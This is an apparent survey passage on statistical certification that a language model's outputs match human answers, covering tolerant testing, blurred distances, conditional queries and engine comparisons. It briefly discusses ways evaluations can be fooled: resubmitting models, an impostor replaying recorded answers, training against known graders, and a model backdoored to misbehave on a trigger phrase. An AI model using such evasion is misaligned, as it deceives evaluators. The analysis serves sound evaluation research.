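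A developer might reply that tolerance is unnecessary because the evaluator can use the test of exact equality, which needs fewer samples, and the developer can retrain after each rejection. An acceptance still certifies that the distance is below ε, as explained earlier, so an unnecessary rejection harms only the developer.

This works well for a model whose errors are small and evenly spread. The model in the opening table that is off by 10% on every answer passes 79% of the time, and with two attempts, each using fresh human answers, it has a 96% chance of passing at least once. The model at distance 0.02 passes only 5% of the time. Retraining helps it only if the new version has fewer large errors, and the developer can't learn from a rejection where those errors are.

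Repeated attempts also weaken the certificate. If a developer submits a series of models that are all 0.1-far, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40% after ten attempts and 64% after twenty. A developer whose models are all at distance 0.02, with the errors described above, has the same chances, so an acceptance after many attempts does not distinguish the two developers.

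The standard correction is to divide the allowed error by the number of attempts. For twenty attempts and a total error of 5%, each test may accept a 0.1-far model at most 0.25% of the time, which takes about 157,000 human answers instead of 116,000. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the evaluator can allow attempt number k an error of δ/(k(k + 1)), since these errors add up to at most δ however many attempts there are. The correction makes the certificate valid again, but it also cuts the chance that a model at distance 0.02 passes to 0.25% per attempt, or 5% over all twenty. A model at distance 0.01, with half as many large errors, still has a 28% chance of passing each time and would almost certainly pass within twenty attempts.

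Collecting fresh human answers for each of twenty tests would require about 3.1 million answers, more than the lower bound for a tolerant test. The evaluator can instead reuse one sample of 157,000 if the developer learns only that each model failed. Testing stops at the first acceptance, so a new model is tested only when all earlier ones have been rejected, and the developer could have chosen the whole sequence in advance. The sequence therefore doesn't depend on the human sample, and the error probabilities of the twenty tests still add up to at most 5%. This argument fails if the evaluator also releases scores or examples, because the developer can then fit the next model to that sample. Reusing the sample also makes the verdicts on similar models similar, so small changes give the developer few new chances to pass.

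Some developers may resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier sample. *Replicable Uniformity Testing* (2024) describes testers that usually give the same verdict on fresh samples, even when the distribution is neither uniform nor far from uniform, and that need far fewer than n samples. These testers make resubmission less useful, but they don't guarantee that a close model will pass.

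Requiring a small error rate per attempt adds very little to the number of samples a tolerant test needs. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a test that needs on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/(ε2 − ε1)² samples. For n = 1,000,000 outcomes, lowering the error rate δ to one in a million adds about 14 to the million in the numerator.

A developer who uses the test that needs fewer samples and wants a guarantee of passing has to bring the model's distribution within about 0.001 of the human one. Learning an arbitrary distribution over a million outcomes to that precision takes on the order of a trillion human answers, although a model that generalizes well across prompts may need far fewer.

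## Outputs that never repeat

A 100-token answer with two equally likely tokens at every position can take 2^100 forms, or about 10^30, so an evaluator would need around 10^15 answers before expecting a repeat. The testers described so far depend on repeats. An answer that occurs only once adds nothing to the closeness statistic Z, so if no answer recurs, Z is zero whether the model matches people exactly or shares no answers with them.

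Real models strongly favour some texts over others, so the worst-case order of √n/ε² could be too pessimistic for a particular model.

### The cost for one particular distribution

In *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, Valiant and Valiant determine how many samples identity testing takes for each known distribution, up to constant factors. The calculation starts from the full list of known probabilities.

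1. Remove the largest probability.
2. Remove the smallest probabilities, up to a total proportional to ε.
3. Raise each remaining probability to the power 2/3, add up the results, and raise the sum to the power 3/2. Call the result R.

The test needs on the order of R/ε² samples, or 1/ε if that is larger. For n equally likely outcomes, R is about √n, which gives the familiar √n/ε². Suppose a model has a million possible answers, puts 99% of its probability evenly on 1,000 of them and spreads the last 1% over the rest. R is then about 31, compared with 1,000 if all million answers were equally likely. At ε = 0.1, the number of samples needed falls from the order of 100,000 to the order of 3,100. The result also covers infinitely many outcomes, so it applies to texts without a length limit.

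The removed outcomes don't matter because errors there are easy to find. If people give the model's rarest answers much more often than the model does, counting the human answers in that group reveals it. An error in the largest probability must be balanced by errors elsewhere, since probabilities add up to 1. The tester therefore counts the samples in the rare group and, for the other outcomes, computes a version of Pearson's statistic that divides each term by the known probability to the power 2/3.

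*Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"* (Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues, 2018) derives a simpler lower bound from this result. Let p0 be the probability of the most likely outcome. No remaining probability p exceeds p0, so p^(2/3), which equals p/p^(1/3), is at least p/p0^(1/3). Summing this inequality over the remaining outcomes and raising both sides to the power 3/2 shows that R is at least 1/√p0, times a factor close to 1 when ε and p0 are small. For a constant ε, certification therefore takes at least on the order of 1/√p0 samples.

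This number comes from how rarely samples repeat. Two samples agree with probability at most p0, so m samples contain at most about m²p0/2 repeats on average, and repeats stay rare until m reaches 1/√p0. Short or predictable answers need fewer samples. If nearly all the probability lies on s outcomes, on the order of √s/ε² samples are enough, however many other outcomes are possible. But for long answers to open-ended questions, even the most likely text is usually extremely improbable.

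### What physicists do instead

Researchers who build quantum computers faced this problem before anyone tried to certify language models. In random circuit sampling, they program a device of N qubits (the quantum version of bits) with a random sequence of operations and read out a string of N zeros and ones. Quantum mechanics assigns a probability to each of the 2^N possible strings, and the device must produce strings with those probabilities. If it succeeds and no ordinary computer can do the same in a reasonable time, the device has shown a quantum advantage.

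To convince a sceptic, one would like to certify from the strings alone that the device samples from nearly the right distribution. Hangleiter and colleagues prove that this takes at least on the order of 2^(N/4)/ε² strings for most random circuits. The bound holds even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power and a complete list of the target probabilities. There is evidence that the probabilities follow an exponential pattern, and in that case R is close to √(2^N). For a 98-qubit device and ε = 0.1, that means about 5 × 10^16 strings, ignoring constants. The experiments so far have collected thousands to millions of strings for each circuit size, according to Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*

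Certification is hard because the probability is spread so evenly, not because the distribution is hard to compute. Fair coin tosses are trivial to simulate, yet a long string of them is just as hard to certify. Ironically, Hangleiter and colleagues point out, the usual proofs that ordinary computers cannot imitate these devices rely on the same evenness that rules out certification. They contrast this with Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers. Its intermediate quantum output is spread over too many outcomes to certify, but anyone can check the final answer by multiplying the factors.

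Instead of a certificate, experimenters report a score called the linear cross-entropy benchmark:

score = 2^N × (average target probability of the observed strings) − 1.

A perfect device produces likely strings more often than unlikely ones and scores about 1, while a device that outputs uniformly random strings scores about 0. The evaluator needs relatively few strings but has to compute the target probability of each one.

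A high score doesn't imply a small TV distance. A device that always output the most likely string would score about 36 on a typical 53-qubit circuit, far more than a perfect device, even though its TV distance from the target would be almost 1. Similarly, if an imitator were scored by how common its answers are among people, it could do best by always giving the most popular answer.

A related score, the cross-entropy difference, does bound the distance if the device's distribution has at least as much entropy as the target (roughly, is at least as spread out). The score is the average of ln(1/p) over the device's strings minus its average under the target, where p is a string's target probability. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (Hangleiter, 2020) explains the argument. Under the entropy condition, the difference is at least the KL divergence from device to target. Pinsker's inequality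 then bounds TV, so a difference of 0.02 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1. Noise often spreads a distribution out, but checking that it has done so takes exponentially many strings. There is no comparably simple condition for the linear score.

Physicists mostly use the linear score to estimate fidelity, the overlap between the quantum state the device prepared and the intended one. Hangleiter explains that the score and the fidelity agree if errors affect qubits locally and the error rate is below a constant divided by the number of qubits. Above that threshold, the score can be much larger than the fidelity. Experimenters test these assumptions by measuring the errors of individual operations, then of operations run in parallel, then of larger circuits.

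Teams can't compute the score for the largest circuits either. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) estimates that computing a single target amplitude, which determines the probability, would take about 10^27 operations. Teams therefore extrapolate from smaller or simplified circuits, or run a circuit forwards and then backwards and check how often the device returns to its starting state. Researchers later computed the score directly for Google's 2019 experiment, and it agreed with the extrapolation.

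The scores are low, around 0.001 on superconducting chips and 0.1 on trapped-ion machines. If errors replace the output with a random string, a score of 0.001 means that one string in a thousand comes from the target distribution. The TV distance from the target is then about 0.37, almost the same as for pure random noise. These experiments support the claim that a device does something hard, but they don't show that its distribution is close to the intended one. *Correlations decide a shallow-circuit advantage* (2026) notes that even the hardness of achieving a good score rests on an unproved conjecture, and that a classical algorithm has reproduced 5–12% of the reported scores.

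In another approach, the evaluator chooses a program whose output strings satisfy a secret condition 85% of the time, while the best known classical strategies manage 75%. According to Hangleiter's thesis, a researcher found a way to extract the secret from one such scheme, and others then changed the scheme to block the attack. Passing this kind of test shows a capability but doesn't certify the distribution as a whole.

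Hangleiter thinks the evidence for quantum advantage meets the standard of most physics experiments, which don't have to rule out deliberate deception. A buyer who suspects the seller of a quantum computer of cheating has reason to want stronger evidence. An evaluator of language models is often in a position more like the buyer's, since the developer benefits if the model passes. The evaluator also lacks a tested theory of how the model's errors arise. Physicists have such a theory for quantum computers, and it justifies their use of a substitute score.

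### Why difference can be shown and similarity cannot

Reply times measured with unlimited precision never repeat. Hore and Barber prove that for such continuous distributions, no number of samples is enough to certify closeness in TV without making assumptions. The certification method described earlier relies on an upper bound on the distance. If no single value has positive probability under both distributions, any valid upper bound must equal 1 with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the distributions are identical. An evaluator could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting 1 with probability 1 − δ and 0 otherwise.

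The proof uses an impostor that replays old samples. Suppose a developer records a trillion human reply times, and the impostor picks one at random for each reply. An evaluator who collects 10,000 of its replies has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting the same recording twice. Without a repeated recording, the data are 10,000 independent human reply times, exactly what a perfect imitator would produce. But the impostor's TV distance from the human distribution is 1, because it only uses times on its list, and a new human reply has probability zero of matching one of them exactly.

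A valid upper bound must be 1 for the impostor, except with probability δ. Since the perfect imitator's data look the same, the bound must almost always be 1 for the perfect imitator too. In general, m samples from a list of N recordings contain a repeat with probability at most m(m − 1)/(2N), which we can make as small as we like by lengthening the list.

The theorem doesn't cover texts, because they are discrete, but the impostor works almost as well on them. The probability that a person's answer is on a list of N recorded answers is at most N·p0, where p0 is the probability of the most likely answer. With the 2^100 equally likely answers from the opening example and a trillion recordings, this is less than 10^(−17). So the impostor's distance from people is almost exactly 1, yet 10,000 samples will hardly ever expose it.

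The same impostor gives a direct proof of the 1/√p0 bound. If its list has 0.1/p0 entries, the impostor is at a distance of at least 0.9. A tester with error rates of 5% can accept a perfect imitator and reject the impostor only if the sample contains a repeated recording with probability at least 90%, which takes at least 0.42/√p0 answers. A more generous margin therefore hardly helps when answers don't repeat. In the example, even certifying that the distance is below 0.9 would take about 5 × 10^14 answers.

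An evaluator can still establish a lower bound on the distance, because one event is enough to show a difference. Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to count replies that begin with "Certainly", and finds 300 among 1,000 model replies and 50 among 1,000 human ones. The observed difference is 0.25, and by Hoeffding's inequality, chance accounts for at most about 0.055 of it at 95% confidence. The TV distance is therefore at least 0.195 at that confidence, whatever the two distributions are. To establish similarity, the evaluator would have to rule out a large difference for every event, including "the reply is on the impostor's list".

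### Blurred total variation

Hore and Barber's remedy is to compare the two distributions after adding the same kind of random noise to both. Let X be a human outcome, Y a model outcome, and ξ and ξ′ independent noise, usually from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The blurred TV distance with bandwidth h is

TV_h = TV(X + hξ, Y + hξ′).

The blurred TV distance is the TV distance for a judge who sees each outcome only through noise of size h. In an earlier example, every human reply took 10 seconds and every model reply took 10.01, so the TV distance was 1. With noise of size 0.1 seconds, the blurred distance is 0.04.

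Blurring never increases the distance. The blurred distance approaches the ordinary one as h approaches zero, and falls to zero as h grows. With bell-curve noise, the blurred distance falls steadily, and at any fixed h it is zero only if the original distributions are identical.

The impostor is no longer a problem because its blurred distance is small. A trillion recorded reply times, each smeared out a little, closely reproduce the smooth distribution of human reply times. A certificate that accepts the impostor is therefore correct about the blurred distance.

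To get an upper bound from m1 human and m2 model samples, the evaluator blurs the two sets of observed values, computes the TV distance between them and adds

√( (ln(1/δ)/2) · (1/m1 + 1/m2) ).

This is valid for any distributions and any sample size. Random variation raises the observed blurred distance on average. That was a problem for the distance estimates in the previous section, but it only makes an upper bound more conservative. The observed distance is also unlikely to fall far below its average, because replacing one sample changes it by at most 1/m1 or 1/m2. With 10,000 samples from each side and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.017, so an evaluator can certify a blurred distance of 0.1 if the observed one is at most 0.083.

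For the lower bound, the evaluator has to remove the inflation. Hore and Barber split the human sample and the model sample in half and measure the blurred distance between the two halves of each. They then subtract both distances from the observed distance, along with an allowance about three times as large.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so the paper also gives a version based on random simulation, with a slightly larger allowance. It was tested on pairs of bell curves with different centres. The observed blurred distance followed the true one closely, and the upper bound stayed well below 1 even at fairly small bandwidths. At very small bandwidths, the observed distance was close to 1 even for identical distributions, because the blur was too small to make neighbouring points overlap.

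The bandwidth, like the margin, affects what the certificate means, and a developer who could choose it freely after seeing the data would choose a large one. Hore and Barber give a bound that holds for all bandwidths at once, so choosing one after seeing the data is statistically valid. In the example, using this bound doubles the allowance to 0.035. To choose a bandwidth, they suggest mixing the human and model samples, splitting the mixture randomly into two groups, and taking the smallest bandwidth at which the bound for these groups falls below ε. Any difference between the groups is due to chance, so this is the finest resolution at which the sample could show similarity, though it may still be too coarse for the harm in question.

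### High dimensions

An evaluator must turn texts into points in space before blurring them. One way is to use an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions or more, and blurring works poorly when data spread across that many dimensions.

Hore and Barber study distributions spread fairly evenly through a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions with 10,000 samples, their impossibility result applies only to bandwidths below roughly a ten-thousandth of the radius, ignoring constants. As the dimension grows, points move apart, so a small blur no longer makes them overlap. In high dimensions, the result covers bandwidths up to order 1/√(ln m), where m is the number of samples, or about a third of the radius for 10,000 samples. Bandwidths much larger than the radius are useless because they make any two distributions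 in the ball look alike. This leaves only a narrow range in which a certificate is both possible and informative.

The relevant number of dimensions is the number the data occupy. If both distributions lie near a flat surface with few dimensions, the blurred distance is nearly the same as it would be on that surface, and the bounds work without anyone having to identify the surface. In simulations with 20 dimensions and 200 samples from each distribution, the observed distance clearly separated identical from different distributions when nearly all the variation lay along one line, but not when it filled all 20 dimensions. It is an open question whether the result extends to curved surfaces and whether these bounds are useful for evaluating generative models.

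The embedding, as well as the bandwidth, determines which differences a blur hides. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time when people never do, and the embedding places that answer far from all human answers, the blurred distance will be about 0.02, as it should be. But if the embedding puts "reset the password" very close to "do not reset the password", a model could replace one with the other every time with little effect on the blurred distance. One wrong digit in an account number or a drug dose could have just as little effect.

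### Other ways to limit the judge

Blurring restricts what a judge can see, and sorting answers into categories does so more directly. Alternatively, judges can read the full answer but ask only questions fixed in advance.

| Method | Number of samples depends on | Example of a difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse categories | Number of categories | Polite and abusive refusals, if both count as "refuse" |
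| A fixed set of graders | Number or variety of graders | A leaked password that no grader looks for |
| Blurring | Bandwidth and the dimensions the data occupy | A changed digit that barely moves the text in the embedding |

With k categories, n becomes k and all the earlier testers work again, but closeness between the category distributions doesn't guarantee closeness between the text distributions. Hangleiter and colleagues make the same point about quantum devices, where coarse categories help rule out plausible alternatives such as uniform noise but don't protect against a distribution designed to pass. One proposal groups strings by their target probability. A device could produce half the strings in every group twice as often as it should and never produce the other half. All the group totals would be right, but the TV distance would be 0.5.

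Fixed graders avoid this problem for every harm that at least one of them can recognize. The number of samples needed then doesn't depend on how many texts are possible, as in the earlier example with 1,000 yes-or-no graders. The impostor that replays old human answers would pass because its rates of refusals, insults and leaks all match the human ones, and for many purposes it should pass.

A developer can be more capable than the graders, though. Hangleiter and colleagues report an observation by Brandão about boson sampling, another quantum sampling task, which uses photons. For most boson sampling devices and any limit on the size of the judge's circuit, there is an ordinary circuit whose outputs no judge within that limit can distinguish from the real device's. This cheating circuit has to be larger than the judge, but only by a polynomial factor. For language models, this suggests that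 a fixed set of graders is weakest against a developer who knows them and can train a more powerful model against them.

When the aim is safety, categories and graders have an advantage over blurring because people can look at the list and argue about whether it covers the harms they care about. It is much harder to tell which harms a bandwidth of 0.3 in a 1,000-dimensional embedding leaves out.

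### One human answer per situation

Sometimes the answers are simple but the situations don't repeat. A customer's conversation with a help desk happens once, and one employee handles it, so the evaluator has a single human answer for each situation.

Suppose every situation calls for a yes or a no, and a model says yes half the time in each. If people are evenly divided in every situation, the model matches them perfectly. If people all give the same answer in any one situation, but that answer varies across situations with no pattern the evaluator could anticipate, the model's distance from people is 0.5 in every situation. In both cases, human answers collected once per situation look like a series of fair coin tosses. The evaluator therefore can't tell the two cases apart, however many situations there are, even with full knowledge of the model's probabilities.

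The evaluator can still test whether averages are close. In both cases, people and the model say yes half the time overall, and an equivalence test on that rate will succeed. An equivalence test will also succeed on the share of answers that a grader finds acceptable, where the grader sees both the situation and the answer. These results are useful, but they don't bound the model's distance from people within each situation, or even the average of those distances.

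A second human answer to each situation changes this. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let p and q be the probabilities that a human and the model say yes. If two people answer independently, the product (first answer − q) × (second answer − q) has an average of (p − q)². When q is 0.5, this is 0 if people are evenly divided and 0.25 if they always agree. With 10,000 situations and 20,000 human answers, if the products averaged zero, we could be about 95% confident that the average of (p − q)² is below roughly 0.004, which puts the average distance between p and q below about 0.064. Two answers per situation are enough here because there are only two possible responses. With long free-form texts, the second answer would almost never match the first.

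Comparing records of different situations is harder still. Suppose a company has last year's conversations handled by employees and this year's by a model, and no situation appears in both. The company wants to test whether employees and the model would respond alike in the same situation. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves that when situations vary continuously and so never recur, any test that wrongly reports a difference at most 5% of the time also detects any real difference at most 5% of the time.

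In this setting, the evaluator cannot even show that the model behaves differently from people. If the model refuses twice as many requests as the employees did, this year's requests may differ in a way that justifies more refusals. Because no request occurs in both sets, a sufficiently detailed rule could account for all the answers on both sides. This problem does not arise if the evaluator uses the same sampling procedure to draw situations for people and the model, as in the earlier sections, since a difference in overall refusal rates must then come from the responses. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish their problem from designs in which both sides respond to the same situations.

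Their proof builds on a result about conditional independence, which means that two quantities are unrelated once a third is held fixed. Shah and Peters, in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), showed that no valid test can detect any violation if the third quantity is continuous and the distributions are otherwise unrestricted. Here the first two quantities are the response and its source (person or model), and the third is the situation. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a version of the result by the same resampling argument that Hore and Barber use. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) points out that when the situations fall into a limited number of recurring types, there are valid tests that detect any fixed difference with enough data.

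A weaker guarantee requires only that the error rate approach 5% eventually, at a speed that may depend on the distribution. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows that this makes it possible to construct a test that eventually detects every dependence above a chosen strength. But no such test has a good chance of detecting every dependence, however much data it gets. The weaker guarantee isn't enough for a certificate, because the evaluator never knows whether the sample is large enough for it to apply.

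The usual solution is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar situations lead to similar distributions of responses. The evaluator can then group neighbouring situations and treat each group as a single repeated situation. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) studies tests of this kind. Lee and colleagues instead reweight one set of records to match the mix of situations in the other. This works if the evaluator can accurately estimate how much more common each situation is in one set than in the other.

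Reply times plausibly vary smoothly with message length, but the smoothness assumption is less plausible for instructions in which a single word changes the right response. A model trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears would violate the assumption badly. Grouping each request that contains the phrase with similar requests that don't would hide the misbehaviour in the average.

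## What changes when probabilities can be read or texts continued on request

In the earlier example of 100-token answers, an evaluator who sees only finished texts needs around 10^15 of them before expecting a repeat. An evaluator who can read both models' probabilities needs only 185 texts to estimate the total variation distance between the models to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many texts are possible.

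Price and colleagues study three ways of querying a language model that reveal more than finished texts do. The evaluator chooses a prefix, meaning the beginning of a text, and the model returns one sampled next token, a list of next-token probabilities that varies slightly from query to query, or the exact probabilities.

| Access | Order of queries needed to estimate TV to within ε | Example |
|---|---|---|
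| Finished texts only | Nearly K^L in the worst case | More than 10^600 |
| A token sampled after any prefix | L²K/ε² | 500 million |
| Next-token probabilities with relative error σ | (L + L²σ²)/ε² | 59,000 for σ = 0.019 |
| Exact next-token probabilities | L/ε² | 50,000 |

The example assumes texts of L = 500 tokens, K = 20 possible tokens at each position and ε = 0.1. It ignores constant factors, and for sampled tokens and noisy probabilities it also ignores a factor of log²(1/ε), which is about 5.

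K is often small because many services let users restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. The developers of Qwen, a family of language models, recommend sampling from the top 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 151,643. An earlier bound for prefix sampling grew with the size of the whole vocabulary and would give about 2 × 10^18 queries here. The new bound may still be higher than necessary, because Price and colleagues prove only that a test needs at least on the order of LK/(ε² log K) queries, or about 330,000 in the example.

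These methods estimate the distance, so allowing for a close but imperfect model requires little extra data. With exact probabilities, about 2,400 texts are enough to accept a model at distance 0.05 and reject one at 0.10, with a 5% chance of either error. With finished samples alone, the lower bound for the same task was 1.9 million samples, before constant factors, even with only a million possible outcomes.

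### Estimating the distance from exact probabilities

Let π(x) and μ(x) be the probabilities that two models give to a text x. The evaluator proceeds as follows.

1. Toss a fair coin to choose one of the models, and have it write a text x.
2. Read the probability that each model gives to every token of x after the tokens before it. Multiplying one model's probabilities together gives π(x), and multiplying the other's gives μ(x).
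3. Compute the score |π(x) − μ(x)| / (π(x) + μ(x)).
4. Repeat with fresh texts and average the scores.

The coin toss makes x appear with probability (π(x) + μ(x))/2. Multiplying this by the score gives |π(x) − μ(x)|/2, and summing over all texts gives the TV distance, so the average score is an unbiased estimate of that distance. Here is the calculation if the earlier help-desk figures belonged to two models.

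| Answer | π | μ | Chance of drawing it | Score | Chance × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| Ask a further question | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.025 |
| Pass the call to a supervisor | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Reset the password | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.333 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | | 0.150 |

Every score lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) texts are enough. Longer texts don't raise that number, but each one takes more queries to write and score, which adds the factor L. Price and colleagues also use a version that draws texts from only one model and averages 1 − μ(x)/π(x), counting negative values as zero.

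The impostor that replays old texts can almost never be detected from finished samples, but it fails this test immediately. Nearly every new text from the other model scores 1, because the impostor gives it probability zero. The old texts score almost 1, because the impostor gives them a far higher probability than the other model does.

Any method needs at least on the order of L/ε² queries. The proof uses pairs of models whose texts fall into many blocks. Within a block, the models can differ only in the last token of a path that the evaluator has to discover one token at a time. The evaluator needs about L queries to find out whether the models differ in a given block, and has to check about 1/ε² blocks to estimate the share in which they differ.

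Testing for exact equality takes even fewer queries. *Tight Lower Bound on Equivalence Testing in Conditional Sampling Model* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar, 2023) cites a result that about 1/ε queries are enough when the evaluator can both sample and read exact probabilities. If the distance is at least ε, a text from the first model has π(x) > μ(x) with probability at least ε. Thirty texts are therefore enough to detect a difference of ε = 0.1 with 95% probability. But this test would reject almost any real imitator, and it fails if the probabilities contain noise.

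### Removing noise by asking again

A served model can return slightly different probabilities each time it processes the same prefix. This noise inflates the estimated distance, because |π(x) − μ(x)| is positive whenever the two readings differ, even if the models are identical.

The evaluator can query each prefix r times and average the answers. If a single reading has relative variance σ², the average has relative variance σ²/r, and the product of L averages, one for each position in the text, has about Lσ²/r. To keep the error in the score below ε, r has to be of order Lσ²/ε². Scoring 1/ε² texts therefore takes of order L²σ²/ε⁴ queries in total.

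Price and colleagues reduce ε⁴ to ε², up to logarithmic factors, with multilevel Monte Carlo. They score many texts with few repeats each, which keeps the work per text low but biases the estimate. On a smaller set of texts, they compute the score once with few repeats and once with about twice as many, and add the average difference to the estimate as a correction. Further corrections use more repeats and even fewer texts. Both scores in a correction are for the same text, so their difference varies little and a small set is enough. On real 2,000-token texts, the saving was at most a factor of 1.3 compared with the best fixed number of repeats chosen in hindsight.

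Averaging over repeated queries can also show whether an apparent difference is real. In one experiment, researchers compared two pairs of low-level routines for running the same model. One pair consisted of a routine and an automatic setting that selects that same routine. Single queries showed differences of nearly the same size in both pairs. With more repeats, the estimated distance for this pair fell to the level found by comparing a routine with itself, while the distance for the other pair settled at a positive value.

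Prefix sampling is an extreme case of noise. Each sampled token is in effect an estimate that gives that token probability 1 and all others probability 0. This estimate is correct on average, but its relative variance can be almost K. Substituting K for σ² gives the L²K/ε² in the table.

Rare tokens increase the number of samples this takes in practice. In the engine comparison described below, the least likely token in a typical text had a probability of about 0.0008, so it takes more than a thousand samples per position to see every token. A simple estimator with 250,000 samples per text gave a distance of 0.16, while calculating it from the probabilities gave 0.586. This error is dangerous for a certificate because having too few samples made the models look closer than they were.

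### The same weights on two engines

Price and colleagues applied their method to vLLM and SGLang, two inference engines (programs that run language models). Both engines ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights and sampled from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Each generated 512 texts of 500 tokens from a request for a story about a robot learning to paint. The estimated TV distance between the engines was 0.586, so a judge who knew both sets of probabilities could identify which engine produced a single story about 79% of the time.

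Half of the distance came from stories containing a token that one engine had in its top 20 and the other did not. The rest came from small differences that accumulate over a story. Where both engines allowed a token, its log probabilities under the two engines typically differed by about 0.05. If these differences are independent, they add up to about 0.05 × √500, or 1.1, over 500 tokens, so the engines' probabilities for the whole story differ by a factor of about three.

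Such a measurement is easy to get wrong. Both engines offer a function that returns the probability of a given text, but it doesn't follow the same steps as generation. SGLang's function gave probability zero to 37% of the stories that SGLang had generated. The researchers instead made each engine generate every story again, forcing it to choose the recorded tokens, and noted the probabilities at each step.

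The estimate also depended on the settings.

| Setting | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Story prompt, top 20 tokens, batches of 512 | 0.586 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |
| Top 5 tokens | 0.86 |
| Top 100 tokens | 0.45 |
| Coding prompt | 0.37 |

A batch is a group of requests that an engine processes together. The figures for 256 and 1,024 show that changing only the batching changes the probabilities enough to move the estimate by more than a quarter. They are not distances between engines running at those batch sizes, because the stories still came from batches of 512. The coding prompt probably gave a lower figure because the model's next token is more predictable when it writes code, and the engines' probabilities differ less for predictable tokens.

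These results are a serious problem for a certificate attached to weights alone. Suppose the weights are certified to produce stories within 0.1 of the human distribution. If that is true on one engine, then by the triangle inequality the other engine's distribution is at least 0.486 from the human one. A certificate of closeness within any ε below 0.293 must be false on at least one of the two engines. A certificate therefore has to specify the engine and its version, the sampling settings, the batching, the prompts and the length of the texts. Even that may not be enough for a commercial service, which batches each request with whatever other customers send.

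A certificate for coarser outcomes might still hold if the engine changes. Sorting texts into categories can greatly reduce the distance between two engines' outputs, so the engines can word their stories differently and still refuse the same share of dangerous requests. Price and colleagues measured only the distance between full texts, and only for one small model.

### Asking for a sample from any chosen set

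Prefix sampling is one kind of conditional query, in which the evaluator names a set of outcomes and receives a sample from the distribution restricted to that set.

Sampling from a chosen pair of outcomes avoids waiting for repeats. Suppose the reference is uniform over a million outcomes, and the evaluator picks two at random and asks for 500 samples restricted to that pair. If the unknown distribution is also uniform, the samples split about evenly. In the hardest case for ordinary samples, with ε = 0.1, half of all pairs split 60 to 40. Testing five pairs takes 2,500 samples in total and keeps both error rates below 5%, whereas ordinary sampling would take 116,000. With a trillion outcomes, 2,500 samples would still be enough.

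With conditional sampling, tolerant testing also takes few queries. *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (Narayanan, 2020) proves that tolerant uniformity testing takes about 1/ε² queries, even if every query compares just two outcomes. The previous bound was 1/ε^20.

The advantage of knowing one distribution depends on whether the evaluator can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

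| Access | One distribution known | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | √n/ε² | The larger of √n/ε² and n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) |
| Conditional queries fixed in advance | log n/ε² | log n/ε² |
| Conditional queries chosen as answers arrive | 1/ε² | log log n/ε + 1/ε⁵ |

The entries for conditional queries are the best known upper bounds, omitting smaller logarithmic factors. *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries* (Acharya, Canonne and Kamath, 2014) showed that closeness testing needs at least order √(log log n) adaptively chosen queries, whereas identity testing needs a number that doesn't depend on n. Chakraborty and colleagues raised the lower bound to about log log n, which matches how the best tester's query count grows with n.

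The difference arises because an evaluator who knows a distribution knows which outcomes should be about equally likely. Without that knowledge, the evaluator may query a set with one outcome so common that the others are rarely drawn, or a set with no outcomes that ever occur. The lower-bound proof in *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* uses distributions in which only some of the n outcomes occur, and the number that occur is a power of two. A query is informative only if its set contains a few of these outcomes, and there are about log n possible set sizes to try. An evaluator who can choose each query based on earlier results can roughly halve the number of remaining sizes at each step, so finding the right one takes about log log n steps.

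If the evaluator has to fix every query in advance, both problems take on the order of log n queries, and the gap between them disappears. The gap is also mostly of theoretical interest. For 2^100 texts, log log n is only about 4. At ε = 0.1, the term 1/ε⁵ is 100,000, while log n/ε² is about 6,900, so on these bounds the evaluator would need fewer queries by fixing them in advance.

### When only one side is readable

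Reading the model's probabilities doesn't bring these reductions if the other source supplies only finished texts. This is identity testing, and the number of texts needed in the worst case still grows with √n. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) studies this kind of access for a different purpose, deciding whether a particular model wrote most of a collection of computer programs.

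Their tool, Anubis, groups programs by the probability that the suspected model gives them. It then checks whether each group contains the share of the collection that the model predicts, and whether programs within a group occur about as often as predicted. With about 2,000 samples, it reliably distinguished between several code-writing models. This is good evidence that the method can detect large differences. The method is much weaker as a test of similarity, because long programs rarely repeat, which leaves little data for the comparison within each group. The group shares can match even when the distance is large, as in the earlier example of grouped quantum outputs.

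A readable reference can also be a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Each move between states emits a symbol and has a weight. To get the probability of a string, you multiply the weights along each path that emits it and add up the results. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, show how to compute the total probability of all strings that fit a simple pattern, such as transcripts in which a worker resets a password before checking the caller's identity. If a model is within TV distance ε of the automaton, its probability of producing such a transcript is at most ε higher than the automaton's.

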